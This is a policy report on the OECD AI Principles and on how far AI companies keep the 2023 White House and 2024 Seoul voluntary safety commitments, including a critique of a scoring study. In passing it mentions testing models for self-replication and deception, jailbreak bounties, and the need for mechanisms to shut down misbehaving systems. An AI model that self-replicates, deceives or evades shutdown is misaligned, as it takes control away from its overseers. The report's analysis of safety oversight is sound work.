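# The international AI principles on safety, accountability and transparency, and whether companies follow them voluntarily

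## What the principles require and why they do not bind

The OECD AI Principles are standards for artificial intelligence that governments agreed on in May 2019. They form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brings together 38 mostly wealthy democracies to compare and coordinate economic policy. The principles call for AI systems to be safe, for the people and companies behind them to be accountable for how they work, and for the public to be able to find out what the systems do, but there is no penalty for failing to follow them.

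Governments have still drawn on the text extensively. For example, the European Union and the Council of Europe both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system for their own rules. But no company has signed the Recommendation, and the number of governments that support it does not show whether companies follow it voluntarily.

Companies helped draft the OECD principles. The OECD's committee on digital policy set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into a draft, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up at the start, the 36 OECD members of the time and six others, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD now counts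 47 adherents, including the European Union. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine, which are not OECD members, had also joined by December 2023, according to the OECD's review of the first five years (2024).

At their Osaka summit in June 2019, leaders of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD's text. That gave the OECD's wording some standing in China, India and Russia, none of which was on the OECD's own list of adherents at the end of 2023.

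The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, which is now a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The word "content" was included to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. In May 2024 ministers changed the principles themselves.

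There are five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (1.1)
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, which also covers fairness and privacy (1.2)
- transparency and explainability (1.3)
- robustness, security and safety (1.4)
- accountability (1.5)

Five recommendations to governments follow, on matters such as research funding and skills. Principles 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 bear most directly on how a company tests, documents and explains a system. They apply to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in a system's life. These include developers, who build AI models, and deployers, who use an AI system in their own work or offer it to others. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and the firm that trained the model inside it are both AI actors.

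### Transparency, safety and accountability, clause by clause

Under principle 1.3, AI actors should provide information that helps people in general understand AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do. They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should help people affected by a system understand its output by explaining plainly what led to it. They should also give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it.

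These requirements differ greatly in the work they involve. A developer can describe a model's capabilities and limits once, for everyone, in a system card, a document it releases with the model. Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot takes almost no work. Explaining an output to the person it affects, or equipping that person to contest it, requires work on individual cases. It also usually takes two companies, because the deployer knows the case and the developer knows the model.

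Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk throughout their life, in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" and other adverse conditions. Because foreseeable misuse is included, a developer that could have predicted a particular abuse cannot avoid the principle by pointing to terms of service that forbid it.

The principle also calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or "exhibits undesired behaviour". The threshold is low, since undesired behaviour is enough even without harm. The OECD added this passage in 2024 in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, a main topic at the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The last clause, on information integrity, calls for mechanisms that help people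 get reliable information, where technically feasible and with respect for freedom of expression.

It is less clear who should do all this. The OECD addresses principle 1.3 to AI actors by name. In 1.4, the subjects of the sentences are "AI systems" and "mechanisms", and only an earlier, general sentence indicates who should act, by calling on all AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles". If one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third runs it, the wording does not settle who should provide the off switch. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because once a developer has published the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot decommission other people's copies.

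Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles. The OECD explains that organisations should make sure their systems work properly, take responsibility for this, and demonstrate it through their actions and decision-making. After a bad outcome, they should act to get a better one in future. The OECD does not mention compensation or penalties in this explanation.

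Two duties give the principle some substance. One is traceability, which means that AI actors should keep track of the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's life so that someone can later analyse its outputs and answer inquiries about them. If a screening tool misses tumours in one group of patients, for example, good records would let an investigator find out which scans were used to train it and who approved it for that use. The OECD does not specify who is entitled to inquire.

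The other duty is to manage risk throughout a system's life: design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. One assessment before launch would therefore not be enough. The risks include harmful bias and risks to human rights, including safety, security and privacy, as well as to labour and intellectual property rights. AI actors should also work with suppliers, users and others to address these risks, as appropriate.

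### What changed in 2024

Much of this is recent. In the 2019 text, accountability took up a single sentence.

| Subject | 2019 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI systems | To foster a general understanding | Also covers capabilities and limitations |
| Plain explanation of an output | Factors and logic, to help people challenge an outcome | Data sources, factors, processes and/or logic, to help people understand an output, "where feasible and useful" |
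| Overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system | No provision | In 1.4 |
| Information integrity | No provision | In 1.4, "where technically feasible" |
| Traceability | In 1.4 (safety) | In 1.5 (accountability) |
| Risk management | In 1.4; names privacy, digital security, safety and bias | In 1.5; adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, and narrows "bias" to "harmful bias" |

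Under the 2024 revision, people can expect explanations to cover data sources and processes as well as factors and logic, but only where that is feasible and useful, a condition that the 2019 text did not contain. People who want to contest a decision are arguably worse off, because the 2019 text called for plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors and the logic, while the 2024 text calls only for "information". *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the reverse, with the plain-language requirement moving from understanding to challenging, but a comparison of the two texts does not support this.

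The OECD moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle because, in its view, they apply to all the principles and to all phases of a system's life. The move widens the purpose of record-keeping from making systems robust and secure to supporting all the other principles, so a developer's records should help to answer a complaint about discrimination as well as one about a crash.

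The move also makes figures harder to compare over time. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from around the world to the OECD principles. When they redid the matching for the new text, the share under accountability rose by 8 percent, to 32 percent, purely because risk-related requirements were now under a different heading. Any count of how much "accountability" or "safety" a country or company has delivered therefore depends on which edition of the principles it is based on.

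### Why a breach is hard to establish

These clauses are full of qualifiers. Information should be "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the art", and mechanisms should exist "as appropriate". AI actors should manage risk based on their roles, the context and their ability to act, and the clauses cover only "unreasonable" safety risks.

The clause on explaining outputs shows how this works in practice. It requires plain information on "the sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind a decision. Because of the "and/or", a lender that uses a model to turn down a loan application has arguably done enough if it tells the applicant only that the model drew on data from a credit bureau.

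If the applicant wants to know the factors as well, they would have to argue that giving them was feasible. That depends on how the model works, which only the lender and its supplier know. They would have to argue that it was useful, and the clause leaves open to whom. The lender could still reply that a one-line notice suits the context of a small consumer loan, or that its practice is in line with the state of the art, which is a moving standard that lenders and their suppliers largely set themselves. Even an applicant with a good answer to all of this would have nowhere to take it, because the OECD has not appointed anyone to rule on such disputes. (Credit and data protection laws give applicants more than this in many countries. The example concerns the principle on its own.)

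Some clauses are easier to check. For example, an outsider can open a company's chat window and see whether the company tells people that they are talking to a machine.

There is also a decent case for the qualifiers, because the same few paragraphs have to cover a spam filter and a self-driving car, a two-person start-up and the largest AI laboratories. A rule strict enough for the car would be far too strict for the spam filter. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and after five years and the arrival of generative AI, the principles needed amending rather than replacing. But this flexibility means that nobody can check a company's conduct directly against the text. Someone first has to turn the text into specific questions, and in doing so makes choices that the governments left open.

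### A commitment by governments

Even without the qualifiers the principles would not bind a company, for two separate reasons.

The first reason the principles do not bind is that governments adopted them as an OECD Recommendation, which is not legally binding, rather than as a Decision, which binds all members except those that abstain. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a "political commitment" and expects adherents to do their best to implement it. OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, argues that because countries differ in culture and economic make-up, a non-binding text lets each adapt the principles to its own circumstances at a manageable pace. It still describes adoption as a strong commitment by governments to carry the principles into their national frameworks.

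The other reason the principles do not bind companies is that governments made the commitment. Even a Decision would have bound only states, and would have affected companies only through the laws those states then passed. In the Recommendation, governments recommend the principles to each other in one paragraph, and in the next they call on "all AI actors", including companies, to promote and implement them. But this is only a request, and companies have not promised to comply. The Recommendation sets up no register of companies that accept the principles and no procedure for complaints about those that ignore them. A company comes under a firmer obligation only when a national law imposes one or when it makes a promise of its own. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it.

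The 193 countries that were then members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is the same type of legal text as the OECD's and does not bind them either, but it has much wider support. The follow-up again concerns states. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reports that many countries used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2024 to see how well prepared they were.

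The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further and wrote a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since September 2024, binds the states that ratify it but reaches most companies only indirectly. Article 3 (reproduced in Council of the European Union, 2024) requires each state to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. According to the European Commission (2025), a state can do this by applying the convention's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's handling of public and private actors to the setting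 in which states negotiated it.

States have made different choices. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine opted for other measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The same record lists 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Two years after it opened for signature, it therefore bound nobody, and voluntary texts still provided most of the guidance.

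### How the principles reach companies

One way to put the principles into practice is through national policy. By January 2024, 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, and several, including Italy and Korea, told the OECD that their strategies drew on the principles. Britain based a set of non-binding principles on the OECD's and left each sector's regulator to apply them. Korea turned its own ethics guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for organisations.

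Management standards are another route, and probably the closest to a company's daily work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, building on the OECD principles. The framework is voluntary, and nobody certifies an organisation's use of it. An organisation that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, identifies what a system is for and whom it could harm, chooses how to measure those harms, and decides which to address and how. These steps more or less turn the OECD's clause on risk management into a work plan.

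Independent auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI work. A certificate is evidence that the company runs such a system, but not that any particular model is safe, since a company with a well-run system can still ship a bad product.

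Companies also make their own promises, such as those that leading developers made at the White House in 2023, and file reports under a G7 code of conduct. The OECD runs the reporting system, which is now in its second version, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The wording of these promises and reports is usually more specific than anything in the principles, and companies choose more of it themselves.

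### What the OECD has measured

In the Recommendation, governments undertook to encourage indicators for assessing progress on the principles. The main review so far, published by the OECD in 2024, covers governments. Contact points in 70 jurisdictions report their AI policies to an OECD database, which held 1,020 initiatives in January 2024, 850 of them from adherents to the Recommendation. The OECD also sent a questionnaire to government delegates in December 2023.

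For each of the ten principles and recommendations, the review finds that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents". The evidence on transparency includes public registers where Helsinki and Amsterdam list the algorithms they use, a French law on algorithms in government, and Canadian and European bills that had not yet become law. For safety, the review cites laws on self-driving cars in six countries, and for accountability, a new Spanish supervisory agency and the Korean checklist. These are all policies that governments had adopted or planned. The review does not give the share of companies that tell customers when they are dealing with AI, keep usable records of their training data, or could shut down a misbehaving system.

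In the questionnaire, governments were positive about the principles overall. Those that reported difficulties said the main one was turning such general statements into practical measures. Some wanted a mechanism for monitoring and reporting on progress. One thought more work might be needed to assess whether the principles were effective, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems. Some of the results rest on few responses. For example, the chart of the top risks of generative AI draws on seven respondents.

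The OECD's task in the review was to report on what adherents had done, and adherents are governments. As a result, nobody has systematically followed up the appeal to AI actors. An earlier OECD stocktaking in 2023 also dealt with national strategies and regulation. The OECD.AI Index, launched in February 2026 to track countries' progress, covers the five recommendations to governments, according to the OECD's summary (OECD, 2026). It therefore does not cover transparency, safety and accountability as duties of companies.

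The closest thing to data on outcomes is the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects press reports of harm worldwide. The OECD began with press reports because many incidents never become public. The monitor therefore cannot show how companies that stayed out of the news behaved. The next report on the Recommendation is due by May 2029.

### Five meanings of compliance

There is no official measure of whether companies "comply" with AI principles, so claims about compliance come from researchers, campaigners, governments and the companies themselves. They often mean different things by the word, which has at least five meanings in use. Suppose a company has promised to red-team every new frontier model before release. Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability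 of its time.

A company may comply by *signing*, which anyone can check in a minute by looking at the list of signatories. It may also comply by *publishing a document*, such as a policy on red-teaming. That is nearly as easy to check, but the policy could be thirty pages of detail or one paragraph of good intentions.

*Disclosing conduct* asks for more. The company reports who tested the model, for how long, what they found and what changed as a result. Researchers usually measure this with indicators, which are yes-or-no questions they answer from public material. The method is open and repeatable, but it measures only disclosure. A company that tests thoroughly but doesn't report it will score badly, while one that writes fluently about limited testing may score well.

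*Acting as promised* means that the red-teaming took place, on every model, before release. Public documents seldom contain enough to confirm this, so it usually takes test logs, internal messages or interviews with staff. The systematic way to obtain these is an external audit, in which an outside body checks the company's conduct using non-public evidence. Without an audit, the facts tend to come out by accident, through a leak, a lawsuit or an incident.

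The most demanding sense is *added effect*, meaning what the company does that it would not have done without the commitment. Developers have other reasons to red-team their models. Customers ask about it, a public failure is embarrassing, and some laws now require safety measures. Isolating the effect of the commitment would require knowing how the same company would have behaved without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers can compare a company before and after it signed, or compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. But the companies most willing to sign are likely to be the ones that already do what the commitment describes, in which case signatories would look better than non-signatories even if the commitment had changed nothing.

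Whether a company keeps its promises can be unrelated to whether they change its behavior. A company that promises only what it already does will have a perfect record without doing anything new. Another company that tests two out of ten models might promise to test them all, then test seven. It has broken its promise, but only its promise may have made anyone safer.

Outsiders can measure compliance with the transparency principle more directly than compliance with safety or accountability. Transparency is mostly a duty to disclose, so an outsider can see from a company's publications what it has disclosed, though not whether it is true. Safety and accountability concern conduct inside the company, which its publications can at best describe. Evidence on voluntary compliance is therefore likely to be fullest for transparency, whether or not that is the principle companies follow best.

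## The 2023 White House commitments and how sixteen companies scored

Sixteen AI companies have made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects close to the OECD's principles of transparency, safety and accountability. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence.

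The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the original text. In short, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and independent experts, for dangers that include weapons development, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias
2. share information with other companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards
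3. protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights against hackers and insiders
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws
5. help users tell whether audio or visual content comes from AI
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, what people should and should not use them for, and how they performed in safety tests
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
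8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer

The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody has undone the commitments.

### Which models the promises covered

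Where commitments in the July text mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore did not cover models already on the market.

It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant July 2023, the promises would soon have covered most new flagship models, because these quickly surpassed the 2023 frontier. If it meant the release date, the promises would have covered only a model that beat every competitor's, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models indefinitely without having to red-team them.

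The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September signatories, compares new models with the company's own best model. It therefore covers each company's next flagship, regardless of how it compares with rivals' models, but still leaves out smaller and cheaper models. Neither document makes clear whether the new definition also replaced the old one for the first seven companies.

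The September text was looser in other ways. It recognised that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in AI development. It called for attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a condition absent from the July text. The September text therefore covered more models but gave companies more room to decide what to test them for.

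### How the scoring worked

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied all 30 to each of the 16 companies, which made 480 company-indicator pairs. They took the approach from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier scoring of developers' openness.

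Some of the excerpts were too vague to score directly. For example, the seventh commitment includes a general promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content. The authors decided that a company would earn this point if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. This interpretation is sensible, but the White House might have meant something else.

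They used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected system cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies, then ran an automated search with a language model for each company and indicator and checked the links it returned. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. A company scored one if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise.

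Two of the paper's four authors scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four discussed the rest until they settled on a score for each. They call the 75.6% substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Two people who each gave a one to a random half of the pairs would agree about 50% of the time, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to full agreement. The four attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

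Each indicator counts for 3.3 percentage points. The scorers initially disagreed on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so a gap of one or two indicators between companies means little.

### The scores

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Within these four, each company scored only one indicator more than the next, so their order could easily have been different. Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%, IBM 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43.3%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 36.7%. Apple was last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

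The companies' average score was just over 50%. Wang and colleagues report it as 53.3% in their results, 52% in their abstract and 54% in the abstract of the conference version.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the time. The Forum is a non-profit industry association whose members share information about the risks of advanced models and publish technical reports on managing them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they signed the commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

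Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership alone earned a company two of the 30 points, both for sharing information. But this accounts for only five or six of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The members are mostly large companies or specialist AI laboratories that publish long documents about their models, which probably explains more of the gap.

Early signatories also scored higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. This nearly repeats the finding that Forum members scored higher, since the July group consists of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored no better than Adobe or Stability AI, which signed in September, so the date of signing probably had little effect on the scores.

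The differences between commitments are more informative:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance of audio and visual content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

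Half of the companies got full marks for provenance (information showing where a piece of content came from) because their flagship models did not produce audio or images, which raised the overall score. One of them, Inflection, told the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, in January 2025 that it did not yet have a formal watermarking system. The eight companies whose models did produce such content averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

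These free points raise the overall figures too. Without them, companies satisfied just under half of the indicators that applied to them, and Inflection's and Scale AI's scores drop from 37% to 27%.

Public reporting is the commitment most worth examining because the companies promised to publish information, and outsiders can check whether they did. Four of its seven indicators cover the product's capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, and inappropriate uses. Companies satisfied 86% of these. All sixteen described their models' capabilities, which they also had a commercial reason to do. The other three indicators cover safety evaluations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing, and companies satisfied only 35% of those. Only five of the sixteen published safety evaluations that met the scoring standard.

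However, that standard was stricter than the commitment itself. It required evaluations to address severe dangers such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the commitment mentions dangerous capabilities only as an example and lets companies withhold information that would be irresponsible to disclose. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia had published safety results without a section on such weapons, and all three scored zero.

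The red-teaming scores depended heavily on judgement. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM had hired an outside firm to red-team its Granite model but did not get the point, because it had not described the work in enough detail. IBM seems unlikely to have done less to keep this promise than the other four. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering every danger on the White House's list.

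### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware. A thief would avoid the cost of training the model and escape the safeguards its developer runs around it, such as filters, monitoring and the power to close an account. Safeguards trained into the model would not help much, because the thief could remove them with more training. The developer also cannot recall the copy. A single theft could therefore undo much of what the other safety commitments were meant to achieve.

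Under the third commitment, companies should protect model weights by storing and using them in a secure environment, giving access only to staff who need it for their jobs, and running a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. Each of these measures became an indicator. General cybersecurity earned no credit. Cohere, for example, limited access to its cloud infrastructure, but this did not count as protection for the weights in particular.

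A few companies had published more specific details. Anthropic described two-party controls, which stop any one employee from acting alone, and was the only company to indicate that it had an insider-risk programme. OpenAI had built software to manage access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Microsoft logged access requests to spot unusual ones.

Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure cannot be right if, as they also write, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none got full marks. With three indicators for each company, there were 48 points available. The other five companies could have scored at most two points each, for a total of 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

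Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored two points, and Amazon and Google each scored one. The total is 8 points out of 48, or 16.7%, which is consistent with the lower figure.

The higher figure, 11 points out of 48, results from counting three extra points for Palantir. In the appendix, the authors gave Palantir all three by default because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. In the abstract's figure and in their list of companies with zero, they counted it as having none. The same three points explain why Palantir's overall score is 36.7% in the text and 47% in one of the tables.

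Neither way of scoring Palantir is really satisfactory, because a company with no frontier weights to protect has neither kept nor broken a promise to protect them. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 points out of 45, or 17.8%, so 17% is about right for the companies the commitment applied to, and 22.9% is too high.

Even the lower figure measures only what companies disclosed, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The paper accepts that complete openness about how a company guards its weights could help attackers, but argues that because at least one company satisfied each indicator, the others could probably disclose as much without harm. This is persuasive for the insider programme, since a company reveals very little by confirming that it has one.

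The scores for Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI have a further problem. They were based on Llama 3.3, Nemotron-4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose weights anyone could download. The commitment covers only unreleased weights. These companies still needed to protect models they had not yet released, but a lack of published security measures for Llama 3.3 is not good evidence that Meta broke its word.

### Bug bounties and outside researchers

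The fourth commitment extends bug bounties, an old practice in software, to AI systems. Under a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find a security flaw and report it privately, which gives the company time to fix it. The White House text also covers "unsafe behaviors", so a bounty should reward someone who finds a jailbreak, a reliable way to make a chatbot ignore its safeguards.

The average score on the bounty commitment was 34.4%, with eight companies at zero. This understates how well companies complied. They had promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems or to include those systems in an existing bounty programme, but each option was scored as a separate indicator. Google therefore got only half marks for extending its existing programme to attacks on generative AI. If either option had been enough, eight of the sixteen companies would have passed.

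However, a bounty programme can meet the wording of a commitment and still be of little use for safety. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported an assessment by Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI laboratories. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, the bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta met the wording but did not cover jailbreaks or getting a model to assist with misuse.

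Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, saying it had expanded its programme to include such problems. Their source, a 2023 OpenAI document, predates Stein-Perlman's assessment, so a later change of policy does not obviously explain the difference. At least one account seems to be wrong.

Outside researchers need protection as well as money. Testing a model's safeguards often means asking it for things that the company's terms of use forbid, and a researcher who does so may lose their account or face legal action. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish people who do such research in good faith. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that company policies were suppressing outside research because this protection was unclear and uneven. Wang and colleagues cite that work to support the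 low scores they gave. The two papers are not entirely independent, because Klyman and Bommasani worked on both.

Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant came with a safe harbour policy, and Cohere allowed deliberate stress-testing of its models. Anthropic paid for reports of jailbreaks that worked across many topics, but only from researchers it had invited. The commitment does not mention safe harbour, so a company could fully meet it and still threaten to sue researchers who worked outside its bounty programme.

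### What a zero means

A zero means only that not enough public evidence was found. Apple described red-teaming by its own staff and by outsiders, but scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators, partly because it had not said which risks the testers looked at.

Some companies gave more information when the Brennan Center wrote to signatories in December 2024 to ask what they had done. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company had worked with others on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and for deception by models. The scorers had found no evidence of external red-teaming at Amazon. Inflection, which had scored zero for weight security, replied that it encrypted its model weights and allowed only authorised staff with extra background checks to handle them. Both replies came after the study's cut-off and nobody outside the companies has confirmed them, but they show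 that a low score can reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a lack of action.

The scores can also be too high. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming based on its documents, mainly the system card for o1. But Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," an OpenAI whistleblower told the newspaper. Both accounts may be accurate, since they concern different models, but the scoring method excludes leaks and press reports, so it could not have taken the second into account.

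The researchers gave companies credit for good steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose this rule to treat all companies alike, but they admit that such cases made them doubt whether commitments this broad mean very much.

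Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies on what they publish, even though most of the commitments did not require publication. They argue that the promises were public and prominent, that the companies had themselves spoken in favour of transparency, and that each company controls its own score because it can always publish more. They consider the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the only one that called for publication, but in the first commitment companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the same reports. A zero on either of these two commitments is fair evidence of a broken promise, provided that the model was covered and the scoring criteria match the commitment's text, but a zero on weight security or information sharing is much weaker evidence.

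The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because the authors did not score the companies as they were before July 2023, or any developer that never signed. Companies earned some of their points for work that predates the commitments. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through a task force described in a 2019 source, and two of Meta's points rest on an education programme and a climate partnership that it had publicised in 2022. The authors suspect that the first signatories did well because their business practices already fitted the commitments.

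### What companies replied and what the authors recommend

By the time of the study, eight of the sixteen companies had published or otherwise discussed what they were doing about the commitments. The researchers disputed some of their claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted to see information that was not already public. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

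A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test specifically for self-replication, which the White House text mentions. It did test whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. The authors were more impressed by Anthropic, which kept a web page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it had taken.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations, one of which is that governments word future commitments precisely, stating the goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. Such wording would have settled many of the 117 pairs on which the scorers disagreed, and IBM would have known how much it needed to publish about its outside testers.

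Those drafting commitments should also tailor them to individual companies or to a particular role in the supply chain, which would avoid questions such as how a commitment to secure model weights applies to Palantir. The paper cites the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

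Finally, the public should be able to verify commitments. Each company could report, six months after signing, what it had done on each promise and, ideally, which of those steps it would not have taken otherwise. These reports would remove much of the doubt about whether a company that disclosed nothing also did nothing, though they would still be the companies' own accounts. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be needed. Such assessments would probably help most with the security of model weights, since an auditor could inspect access logs and insider-threat procedures that a company has good reason not to publish.

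## The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to decide in advance which risks they would refuse to take, and to publish those limits. The White House commitments had contained no such promise. Under them, a company could red-team a new model, discover that it helped people make nerve gas, report this and release the model anyway without violating the commitments.

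The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, a few days before the next summit, in Paris, as MLex (2025) reported.

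The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its three headings correspond roughly to the OECD's principles of safety, accountability and transparency, and most of the detail is under safety. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether its models have reached them
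- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all

The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, and to tell the public how they were carrying it out unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighed the benefit. They repeated most of the White House promises almost word for word. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

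This is more precise than anything in the OECD principles, and under one line it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, and their approach "may evolve" as long as they explain the change publicly. The commitments also apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders can argue that none of its models are covered, although it still promised to publish a framework.

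### From threshold to decision

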